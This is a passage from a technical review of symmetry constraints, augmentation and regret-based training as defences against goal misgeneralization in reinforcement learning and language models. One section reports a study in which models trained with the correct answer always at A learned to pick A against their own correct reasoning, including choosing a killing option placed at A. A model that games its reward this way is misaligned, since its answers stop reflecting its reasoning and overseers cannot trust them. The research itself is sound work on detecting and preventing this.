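To train the gate, they use two further networks that predict the next state (and sometimes the reward), one with the symmetry and one without. If the symmetry holds, both can fit the data. If it fails, the symmetric network can predict only an average over the orbit, so their predictions differ. The gate learns to switch the symmetry off for states and actions where this difference is unusually large, for example more than a set number of standard deviations above its mean.

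If λ is 1 where the gate has switched the symmetry off and 0 elsewhere, the bound becomes

D ≤ max (1 − λ)δ / (1 − γ).

In the numerical example, a gate that finds every violation reduces the bound from 10 to 0, but one that misses a single state-action pair with δ = 1 leaves it at 10.

In the grid worlds, the gated agent did better than the strictly equivariant, relaxed and ordinary agents, and its lead grew with the number of obstacles. It also did best on the UR5e arm, where the relaxed agent modelled on Park and colleagues' method was unstable too. But on a swimming robot, whose symmetry is nearly exact, the strictly equivariant agent did slightly better than the gated one. The gated agent's extra networks add to training time, and if a symmetry fails almost everywhere, it does little better than an ordinary agent.

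### What a gate learns from confounded data

The gate compares what happens in a situation with what happens in its transformed versions, so it can distinguish correct equivariance from incorrect only when both are in the data. When a symmetry is extrinsic, the transformed versions are missing, and the data provide no evidence about whether the symmetry holds.

Suppose a designer adds such a gate to an agent in the corner maze. Reflection is a true symmetry if the intended goal is the cheese and a false one if it is the top right corner, but the training data are the same in both cases. No mirrored level contradicts the symmetric predictor during training, so the two predictors should agree throughout and the gate should leave the symmetry on, even if the intended goal is the corner.

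The gate was not trained on mirrored levels, so its output on them depends on how it generalizes. If it switches the symmetry off, the ordinary network takes over, and nothing prevents that network from steering the agent to the top right. The gate can therefore bring back the proxy goal that the symmetry was meant to exclude.

A gate can also make the opposite mistake and treat an accident as a real asymmetry. Suppose a robot can deliver parcels to either of two equally good bins. While it collects its training data, the right-hand bin happens to be full, so deliveries there fail, but the robot can't see why. The predictors disagree about deliveries on the right, and the gate switches the symmetry off. After someone empties the bin, the robot may keep avoiding it, because the data would have looked the same if the bin had been permanently out of use.

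Changing the threshold won't solve this. In their harder grid worlds, Chang and colleagues label a fixed share of each batch as asymmetric, choosing the samples with the greatest disagreement. The designer has to guess this share, and some samples will get the label even if every disagreement comes from noise. None of their experiments uses confounded data. To resolve the confusion, the designer needs observations of the transformed situations without the accidental cause, such as deliveries to an empty right-hand bin.

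### Incompetence and averaged goals

An agent with a false symmetry may score badly because it is incompetent, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. The agent that barely learned when its camera picture flipped at random was incompetent. A success rate of 50% could mean that the sorting robot pushed the objects around aimlessly, or that it reliably put the red cube and the yellow triangle on opposite sides but ignored which belonged on which side. The published success rates aren't enough to tell which it did.

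The second possibility is an averaged goal, which a constructed example makes easier to see. A robot earns 1 for putting a parcel in the left of two identical bins and nothing for the right one. Any delivery ends the episode. The robot starts at a random place, and its designer has built in left–right reflection. Averaging the reward over the group gives

R_E(left bin) = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

R_E(right bin) = (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

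In the averaged MDP, the best policy is to take each parcel to the nearer bin. The robot does this skilfully, but its goal has changed from "the left bin" to "either bin". In the true MDP, it earns the reward half the time. No equivariant policy succeeds more often, because if such a policy goes to the left bin from one starting place, it must go to the right bin from the mirrored one.

The averaged goal also depends on how the designer penalizes mistakes. Suppose the left bin still pays 1, but the right bin now costs something:

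| Reward for the right bin | Averaged reward | Resulting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | deliver to either bin |
| −1 | 0 | none |
| −2 | −0.5 | avoid both bins |

An ordinary network learns the same goal, delivering to the left bin, under all three rewards. But with the false symmetry, a designer who raises the penalty to make the robot more careful may get one that delivers nothing.

The example also shows how loose the bound on values can be. In the first row, ε_R is 0.5 for each delivery, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a gap of 5. The real gap is at most 0.5, because a delivery ends the episode before the error can accumulate.

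Averaged goals are fairly easy to detect, because they reduce reward in training. The symmetric robot succeeds half the time, while an ordinary one would succeed nearly every time. For the same reason, averaging isn't goal misgeneralization in the usual sense.

### False symmetries that training cannot reveal

The network learns the averaged goal only if both members of each mirrored pair occur in the training data. If one member never occurs, it has no weight in the average, so the network can fit the training data perfectly, and the false symmetry causes no error until deployment.

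Another constructed example is a self-driving car trained only in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. Its designer has built in left–right reflection, reasoning that a left bend is the mirror image of a right bend. In training, the car always has the centre line on its left and the edge of the road on its right, and it learns to stay in the middle of its lane. It never sees a mirrored view, with the centre line on its right, so the symmetry is extrinsic and does not hurt performance in training.

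The car may later end up in the left-hand lane of an empty road, perhaps after passing an obstacle. If nothing else on the road distinguishes left from right, the picture is the mirror image of one from training. By the orbit argument, the car must then do the mirror image of what it did in training, so it competently stays in the middle of the left-hand lane, although the intended goal was to drive on the right.

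An ordinary network might also have stayed in the left-hand lane, since its training didn't cover this case, but it could have learned to return to the right. The symmetric network could not, because its symmetry excludes the intended goal, "keep to the right-hand lane", and leaves the proxy goal, "keep to the lane you are in". In the corner maze with the cheese reward, the same mechanism helps the designer.

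More training doesn't fix the car's steering as long as the symmetry stays in place. Suppose the designer adds examples of the car returning from the left-hand lane. A network that learns to steer right out of the left-hand lane must also steer left out of the right-hand lane. The training data now contradict the symmetry, which produces a training error that the network cannot remove.

Before that, the designer has little evidence about whether the symmetry is true. The training error is zero, and so is the error on new stretches of road if the car always drives on the right. A gate would detect no disagreement. The classifier test of Lawrence and colleagues would show that the mirrored pictures are missing, but it would give the same result for the corner maze, where the symmetry is true. The designer can tell the two cases apart only by knowing the task or by testing the car in the left-hand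 lane. Training an ordinary network on flipped pictures, in Procgen for instance, raises the same question of whether the symmetry is true.

The sorting task with grey shades is close to a real example. The symmetric policy could succeed only by pushing the red cube towards the odd-numbered shade, because it treats left and right alike. If someone swapped the shades of the two sides, each new scene would be the mirror image of a training scene. Wherever the symmetric policy had learned to push the red cube to the left, it would now push it to the right. An ordinary policy that had learned "left" would still push the cube to the correct side. Wang and colleagues did not run this test.

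Experimenters who deliberately study false symmetries have to avoid the same trap. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* describes a simulated world that is almost symmetric under 3D rotations, except that one fixed axis is special. Rotations about this axis don't affect the violation, so even a strictly symmetric model could have fitted training data that varied only by those rotations. The experimenters therefore used rotations about random axes.

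A designer may also build in a false symmetry without meaning to. *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein, 2026) shows that networks often have unintended symmetries. Its simplest example is a network that takes two arrows in a plane, u and v, and whose output should stay the same when both rotate together. The designer gives it only the arrows' lengths and dot product, which rotations preserve. But reflections preserve them too, so the network's output can't depend on whether v points to the left or the right of u. After training on a function whose sign depends on this, the network was correct when v was on one side of u and had the wrong sign when v was on the other.

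The same mistake could produce the car's problem. Driving on the right is symmetric under rotation, because the rule is the same whether the car is heading north or south, but it isn't symmetric under reflection. Suppose a designer wants to impose only rotational symmetry, and describes the road by the car's direction of travel u and the direction v to the centre line. If the network receives only lengths and dot products, its inputs don't show which side the centre line is on. Hume and colleagues fix their example by adding an input, the determinant u₁v₂ − u₂v₁, which stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection. For the car, the sign would show whether the centre line is on the left or the right.

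## More varied levels, augmentation and regret-based training compared

A designer who controls the level generator can test some assumptions about the goal instead of building them into the architecture. Training on levels with the cheese away from the corner shows the agent that reaching the corner alone earns no reward, whether or not the task is symmetric. In practice, it is hard to know which levels to add and how many.

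### Moving the coin or the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying only how often the coin was placed randomly during training. They measured capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on the training levels. They measured goal misgeneralization, in which the agent reached the end of the level without the coin, on levels with randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and a larger share reduced it further.

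Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The agents that had seen the coin only at the end of the level in training missed it less often than this baseline, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

In the maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region in the top right corner where the cheese could appear during training. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because even a small region makes the corner an imperfect guide to the cheese.

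The amount of reward an agent loses by following the proxy may explain this. When the cheese is close to the corner, a mouse can head for the corner first and look for the cheese once there. The discount factor was 0.999, so ten wasted steps reduced the reward by only about 1%. But a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin in the middle of the level may lose the whole reward.

### Two theorems about rare levels

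Abdel Sadek and colleagues relate the risk of goal misgeneralization to the share of distinguishing levels in training. They scale the reward so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and assume that the policy can see the whole level. A level is C-distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can score more than C below the best possible return on the true goal. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment.

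Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes expected return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose training may stop at any policy within ε of the maximum. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole range of returns, in distinguishing levels, so its expected loss in training is at most α. For example, if α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, training could accept this policy.

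The second theorem uses regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the policy's own return. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there. If the cheese is 20 steps away in another direction and the mouse never touches it, its regret is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. Minimax regret training aims to minimize the policy's largest expected regret over all possible mixtures of levels.

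A policy that sees the level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, and in any mixture of levels in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only these policies stay within ε of the optimum in every possible mixture.

The guarantee assumes that an adversary can find the levels with the most regret, that the designer can train the agent in them, and that the reward in those levels correctly expresses the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the designer may need a different assumption if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. A symmetry is one candidate for that assumption.

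The two methods can also work together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the second theorem to any restricted set of policies, such as the equivariant ones. Regret is then relative to the best allowed policy for each level, and the bound becomes ε + g. Here g is the smallest worst-case regret that an allowed policy can achieve, minus the smallest regret one can achieve in deployment. If the symmetry is true, some equivariant policy is optimal in every level, so g = 0 and the original guarantee holds.

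If the symmetry is false, g can be large. Suppose the delivery robot that earns 1 for using the left of two bins and nothing for using the right one has only two starting places, which mirror each other. If it goes left from the first with probability p, the reflection symmetry makes it go left from the second with probability 1 − p. Its regrets are then 1 − p and p, so the larger is at least 0.5, and g = 0.5. In deployment the robot might always start from the first place, where p = 1 would give no regret, but minimax regret training would still choose p = 0.5 because that minimizes the larger regret.

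### How the methods compared in experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small environments:

- Cheese in the Corner is a 13×13 maze in which the cheese is usually in the top left corner.
- Cheese on a Dish usually puts the cheese and a dish in the same square. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- Keys and Chests usually has 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

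They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training, known as domain randomization, drew levels from this mixture at random. They compared it with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay trains the agent on a buffer of the levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same, but also makes random changes to the levels in the buffer. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse's starting square but not the cheese, so they couldn't turn a corner level into a distinguishing one.

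With domain randomization, agents misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that misgeneralized still did well on the usual levels and often achieved the proxy goal on the distinguishing ones, so their failures came from goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

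In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL was the most robust when it could calculate regret exactly by solving each level. It then resisted goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

A designer usually has to estimate regret, for example by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. This estimate was poor in Keys and Chests because the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomization. The regret-based methods also took about twice as much computing time as domain randomization (roughly 80 minutes per run versus 40 in the two cheese environments).

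Further experiments showed what the result depends on:

- **Training time.** In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't bring it level with most of the regret-based methods.
- **How the input shows the proxy.** The main Cheese on a Dish experiment encoded the dish in six input channels and the cheese in one. When the dish also had only one, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.
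- **What the adversary looks for.** An adversary that selected levels with low return, in place of high regret, filled most of its buffer with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. The agents learned to do well in none of the levels.

When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods had none to select. ACCEL succeeded in that case only when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. A built-in symmetry can exclude a proxy without any distinguishing levels.

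### Symmetry on the same scale

The share of distinguishing levels also lets us compare symmetry against added levels. The comparison below is derived from definitions, and no experiment has tested it.

Let θ be a level, gθ its transformed version, and V(π; θ) the expected return of a policy π in θ. If the task is symmetric and π is equivariant, its value function is invariant, so

V(π; gθ) = V(π; θ).

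Now let Λ be the training mixture, and let Λ_G be the mixture that results from applying a random member of the group to each level. Averaging the equation gives

V(π; Λ_G) = V(π; Λ).

An equivariant policy that does well on the original levels must therefore do equally well on the averaged ones. We can count the distinguishing levels in Λ_G to see which proxies the symmetry excludes.

In the open 5×5 grid with a central start, the cheese is always at the top right in Λ. In Λ_G it is in each corner a quarter of the time, so the share of distinguishing levels for "go top right" rises from 0 to 3/4. In mirrored CoinRun, the coin is at the left end in half the levels, so the share for "go right" rises from 0 to 1/2. The share for "go away from the start" stays at 0 because the coin is always at the end opposite the start.

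The table compares averaging with adding random levels in the open grid. In the last two rows, 10% of the original levels have the cheese on a random square other than the centre.

| Training levels | "Go top right" | "Go to the corner nearest the cheese" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always at the top right | 0% | 0% |
| The same, averaged over four rotations | 75% | 0% |
| 10% with random cheese | 9.6% | 8.3% |
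| 10% with random cheese, averaged over four rotations | 77.1% | 8.3% |

The rotations greatly raise the share for one proxy but don't change it for the other, while placing the cheese randomly raises both slightly. A 75% share against "go top right" is therefore not equivalent to making 75% of levels random, because random levels would count against almost any location proxy.

A high share of distinguishing levels can also be useless. If the start is marked and fixed in the bottom left corner, averaging still makes 3/4 of the levels distinguishing for "go top right". But averaging also moves the start in all of those levels, so they don't determine how the agent behaves in the test levels.

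Symmetry can still reduce the variety of levels a designer needs. In the grid with a central start, training with the cheese in one corner covers one of the six orbits, so an equivariant agent needs five more positions to cover the rest. An ordinary agent that didn't generalize between positions would need 23 more. Symmetry does not reduce the number of positions needed when the marked start is in the bottom left corner.

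### Augmentation in Procgen

A designer who can't change the level generator can still use data augmentation, which only alters images the simulator has already produced, for example by shifting or recolouring them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from domain randomization, which changes the simulator's parameters. Data augmentation can't show what would happen if the agent acted in the altered scene.

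Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) showed in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that simply training PPO on altered pictures causes problems. PPO reuses recorded actions and corrects for changes in the policy by dividing an action's current probability by its probability when it was recorded. Before any update, this ratio should be 1. But if the policy gave an action probability 0.9 in the original picture and gives it 0.3 in a greyscale copy, the ratio is 1/3 even though the policy hasn't changed.

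Their method, DrAC, keeps the original pictures for PPO's own objective and uses the altered ones only in two penalties. For a picture s and its altered version f(s), these are

G_π = KL[π(· | s) ‖ π(· | f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))².

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. V is the critic's estimate. DrAC maximizes PPO's objective minus 0.1 × (G_π + G_V), which encourages both the actor and the critic to ignore the alteration. In three games where naive augmentation with greyscale or random filters did much worse than plain PPO, DrAC with the same alterations did about as well as PPO or better.

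Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the underlying assumption as

π(a | s) = π(a | f(s)).

The action is the same on both sides, which is right for a small shift or a change of background colour, but wrong for flipping a maze from left to right, because the correct move flips too. Raileanu and colleagues themselves note that flipping a picture reverses the rewards for moving left and right.

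Suppose a mouse correctly goes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 at a junction, and does the opposite in the mirrored maze. The actor's penalty is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76.

A mouse that chooses at random in both mazes pays no penalty, and neither does one that always goes right. The correct penalty would compare π(a | s) with π(ga | gs), so that the action flips along with the picture. The critic's penalty needs no such correction, since mirrored states have the same value when the reward is symmetric. (The mismatch is the converse of the one that Wang and colleagues created for an equivariant actor by flipping the picture but not the correct action.)

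With the corrected penalty, augmentation could partly replace a built-in reflection symmetry in the corner maze. In mirrored pictures the cheese is at the top left, and augmentation would train the agent to go there. But the symmetry would be approximate, and a penalty on training pictures wouldn't enforce it in other levels.

DrAC's invariance is approximate too. Raileanu and colleagues measured how much an agent's action probabilities changed when they replaced the background. The average difference was 0.25 for plain PPO and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that selects its augmentation automatically.

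### Which augmentations worked best

Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on the full range of levels, with ten seeds per game. Of the eight augmentations they compared, cropping was best in nine games, colour jitter in three and random filters in two. Flipping was best only in BossFight, and rotation only in CaveFlyer. They cropped by adding 12 pixels on every side and cutting out a random 64×64 window, which shifts the picture by up to 12 pixels.

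The table gives average test returns for some of the games.

| Game | Best augmentation | Plain PPO | DrAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | crop | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| Plunder | crop | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Heist | crop | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Maze | crop | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Climber | colour jitter | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| CoinRun | random filter | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| CaveFlyer | rotation | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| BossFight | flip | 7.7 | 7.5 |

"Best" means best among the eight augmentations, and in BossFight the best one was no better than using no augmentation. Rotation may suit CaveFlyer because the player's ship turns and moves along its own axis, so rotating the picture doesn't change which way the ship should steer relative to its heading.

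Across all 16 games, DrAC with the best augmentation for each game averaged 138% of PPO's test return and 120% of its training return. The automatic version reached 140% and 119%. It favours whichever augmentation has recently led to the highest training return. In the corner maze, this rule would not favour an augmentation for removing the corner proxy, since relying on the proxy doesn't lower training return. It might reject a useful augmentation if removing the proxy slowed learning.

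Cropping probably wouldn't remove the corner proxy either. It moves the maze's walls together with the cheese, so "go to the corner of the maze" remains correct in every shifted training picture. Colour jitter recolours the whole picture, so the agent could still use relative colour as a proxy.

These scores don't show which goals the agents learned. In the standard Procgen maze, the cheese can be anywhere in both training and testing, so an agent that always went to one corner would do badly in training. A rise in the maze score from 5.7 to 6.6 means the mouse finds the cheese more often, but it doesn't show whether the mouse got lost in the levels where it failed or went somewhere else on purpose. The same is true of Equivariant MuZero's rewards in Chaser.

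### Existing tests come close

A brief search found no experiment that trains an equivariant agent on a task designed to produce goal misgeneralization and reports which goal the agent learned. Two recent studies show which factors such an experiment would have to control.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are small decision trees that a person can read. One agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its tree suggested a problem before the test, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. An agent that gets stuck may have lost its skill, so this result alone doesn't establish goal misgeneralization. An experiment therefore has to record where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds.

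The other lesson is to transform the whole level, including the obstacles, whose fixed positions broke the symmetry in the grid worlds of Chang and colleagues. They measured the violation at each state by comparing the optimal values before and after rotation:

|V*(s) − V*(gs)| / |V*(s)|.

In a small maze, the experimenters could calculate this exactly before training. It should be zero wherever the agent can reach the cheese. Otherwise, a poor result might come from a false symmetry in the environment rather than the agent's choice of goal.

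### A direct experiment

Cheese in the Corner would suit a direct test, with the cheese always at the top left in training. Each remaining square independently has a wall with probability 25%, and the mouse starts on a random free square. Rotating the maze therefore does not change the distribution of walls or starting positions, so only the position of the cheese breaks the symmetry.

The experiment could compare five agents:

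| Agent | Training levels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | cheese at the top left | baseline |
| Ordinary | cheese equally often in all four corners | effect of the extra levels alone |
| Equivariant under four rotations | cheese at the top left | main test |
| Equivariant under half-turns | cheese at the top left | moves the corner |
| Equivariant under reflection in the diagonal through the top left | cheese at the top left | leaves the corner in place |

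Comparing the last two agents separates the effect of excluding a proxy from the other benefits of symmetry. Both symmetry groups have two members, so they reduce the number of free weights by a similar amount. But the half-turn rules out a policy of always going to the top left, while the diagonal reflection permits it. If both agents reached cheese in the bottom right corner equally often, something other than the exclusion would have to explain that result.

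The networks must be exactly equivariant from the picture to the action probabilities, including the final dense layers. Experimenters can check this before and after training by rotating pictures and comparing the outputs.

They would then test each agent on three sets of levels that the mouse can solve. The first set has the cheese at the top left and measures skill. The second set has the cheese in the other three corners. For the agent with all four rotations, these levels are inside GT, the set of training levels and their transformed versions. The third set has the cheese away from the corners, so its levels are outside GT for every agent.

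In the second set, the fully rotation-equivariant agent should succeed as often as in the first, apart from sampling error. Any other result would suggest that part of the network breaks the symmetry or that the environment contains a mistake. The ordinary agent trained only on the top left should usually go there, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did.

The result in the third set is open. To distinguish the possible goals, the cheese should be in a square whose nearest corner is not the top left. Leaving out the middle row and column of a 13×13 maze gives four 6×6 quarters. Three of these are away from the top left, and excluding the maze corner in each leaves 3 × 35 = 105 suitable squares.

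In each level, the experimenters would record which of three places the mouse reaches first: the cheese, the top left corner or the corner nearest the cheese. They should use only mazes where a shortest route to one of these doesn't pass through another. If the mouse reaches none of them within the 128-step limit, the result counts as a capability failure. Repeating the test with the cheese hidden from the agent would show how often it touches the cheese by accident.

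If the rotation-equivariant agent goes to the nearest corner, the symmetry has replaced one proxy with another. If it goes to the cheese more often than the ordinary agent trained on all four corners, the architecture has an effect beyond that of adding rotated levels. If the two agents behave alike, augmentation may be the simpler method.

The experimenters could repeat all this with the cheese placed randomly in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the training levels. The derivation above suggests two predictions. If the share of levels that count against "go to the nearest corner" matters more, an equivariant agent should need as many random levels as an ordinary one trained on all four corners, because symmetry doesn't change that share. If the number of different cheese positions matters more, the equivariant agent should need fewer, perhaps only a quarter as many.

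Agents trained identically can learn different goals, so the results should show each agent's choices and not only the average. If one agent in ten learns an unusual goal, eight seeds have a 57% chance of including at least one such agent, and 20 seeds have an 88% chance. Testing five agents at four shares of random levels (including zero), with 20 seeds for each combination, would take 400 runs. At 40 minutes per run, that is about 270 GPU hours, though equivariant networks may run more slowly. The main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues took 1,200 GPU hours.

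A second version could fix the mouse's start in the bottom right corner, opposite the cheese, and mark it. Every test level with the cheese elsewhere would then be outside GT. If the equivariant agent still found the cheese in those levels more often than the ordinary agent, its advantage would have to come from inductive bias.

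## Answer order in language models

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change which one is correct. The 4! = 24 reorderings of four options form a symmetry group. A model that respects this symmetry must choose the same option in every order. If the correct option always comes first in training, "choose the first option" is a proxy goal that earns full reward, like "go to the top right" in the corner maze.

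### Training with the answer always at A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on this kind of question. They turned school maths problems into questions with four options, using another model to write wrong answers based on common mistakes. In the 1,266 training questions, the correct option was always A. A control group trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. The 135 test questions also had shuffled options.

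They trained ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from three open families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average reward. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the reward depended only on the chosen letter and the format.

Always-A training lowered the test accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B from 82% to 31% and raised the share of questions on which it chose A from 26% to 94%. After the same training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, since the Llama model has 8 billion parameters and its accuracy still fell.

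Some models still did the maths correctly. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini judged that a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. The last column is for models trained for another 200 steps on shuffled questions.

| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | Retrained on shuffled questions |
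|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75% of the test questions, so 65.9% is close to the maximum. Qwen2.5-3B had kept its skill but was pursuing the wrong goal. (A stricter check, comparing the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19%.) The figure did not rise in the smallest models, so they may have lost skill instead.

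The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after always-A training, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and by honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose killing.

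Retraining only partly removed the habit of choosing A. Two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions, and the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. A designer who tested only maths accuracy after retraining could miss this.

### What order symmetry would exclude

Suppose a model is exactly invariant to the order of the options, and the options are not labelled with letters. By the orbit argument, its behaviour on questions with the correct option first determines its behaviour on the same questions with the options in any other order. Every test question is a question that the training generator could have produced, with its options reordered, so the test questions all lie inside GT.

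The symmetry therefore rules out "choose the first option". It also makes the two training sets of Mishra and colleagues equivalent, because they differ only in the order of the options. A symmetric model trained on questions whose correct answer is always listed first should do as well as one trained on shuffled questions, apart from random variation.

Making a model symmetric after training doesn't have the same effect. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) average a model's answer probabilities over every order of the options. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 62.1% to 72.0% on a reading-comprehension test. But if a model always chose the first of four options, averaging would give each option a probability of 1/4, so the averaged model would be guessing even if the original model's reasoning had found the right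 answer.

Averaging also takes a lot of computation, since it requires K! runs for K options. Liusie and colleagues reduce the computation by training a small model to reproduce the averaged answers in a single run, but the small model is only approximately symmetric.

### How Set-LLM ignores order

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens through a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Order enters through a position encoding, which numbers the tokens, and through a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Removing the position encoding isn't enough to make a model ignore order, because the model can reconstruct the order from the mask.

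*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both the position numbers and the attention mask. If the question takes up positions 0 to 5, every option starts at position 6. The new mask lets a token in an option attend to the question and to its own option, but not to the other options. Without this mask, the model couldn't distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because each word has the same position number in both and nothing would link "great" to either city.

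The proof that this works is short. Let X be a matrix with one row per token, and let P be the matrix that reorders the rows when the options change places. Each token keeps its position number, so the new input is PX. Let A be the matrix of attention weights. The mask depends only on which tokens belong to the same option, so the new weights are PAPᵀ. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the new output is

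(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW),

because PᵀP is the identity. The layer's output is the old output with its rows reordered, so the layer is equivariant. The model writes its answer after the options, in tokens that P doesn't move, so the answer stays the same.

The table shows results for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. "Every order" counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all answer orders.

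| Model | Average accuracy | Correct in every order | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.3% | 26.9% | 358 s |
| Ordinary, majority vote over all orders | about 60% | about 60% | 8,621 s |
| Set-LLM | 65.0% | 65.0% | 365 s |

Across five base models and four datasets, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary model in 18 of 20 cases and beat the majority vote in 16. Egressy and Stühmer had to evaluate the models at full 32-bit precision, which takes more computation. At lower precision, reordering the options changes the rounding errors, which can add up from layer to layer.

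Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, rebuilt Set-LLM on two larger models. On average, it was 5 to 6 points less accurate than ordinary models that trained on the same data and answered with letters. It did about as well as they did on two datasets whose topics were in the training data, but much worse on a dataset it hadn't trained on. Set-LLM lets the words of the question attend to the options after them, which the original model never did in pretraining. Teng and colleagues think this change damages the model and that fine-tuning repairs the damage only on familiar tasks. However, Egressy and Stühmer found that Set-LLM did better than the ordinary model in 10 of 12 tests on unfamiliar datasets.

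Teng and colleagues' own design, Prism-1, keeps left-to-right attention and scores each option separately. Its accuracy was less than a point below the ordinary model's on Gemma 4 12B and level with it on Qwen3-8B. An exact order symmetry therefore need not reduce accuracy much.

### Training for order consistency

A designer can also keep the architecture unchanged and reward the model for giving the same answer whatever order the options appear in. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present each four-option question in five orders, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. It also earns 1 if it matches the most common choice across the orders, and loses 1 otherwise. They then compare the reward for each answer with the average over all five orders.

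Suppose the correct option is A, the first in the order ABCD. A model that always chooses the first option is right in one of the five orders, so its average reward for correctness is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. It chooses A, B, C, D and D, and only the two Ds match the most common choice, so its average reward for consistency is (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. A model that always chooses the correct option averages 1 on both rewards. The extra orders act like distinguishing levels because always choosing the first option now loses reward. The designer still assumes the symmetry by deciding that the same option remains correct after reordering.

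Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B on MT-Bench, where it had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. It made the same choice in both orders 25.2% of the time before training, 80.6% after ordinary GRPO on reordered questions, and 88.0% with their method. Most of the gain came from ordinary GRPO. On JudgeBench, another set of comparisons, the model trained with their method still changed its choice in about 42% of cases when the answers were swapped.

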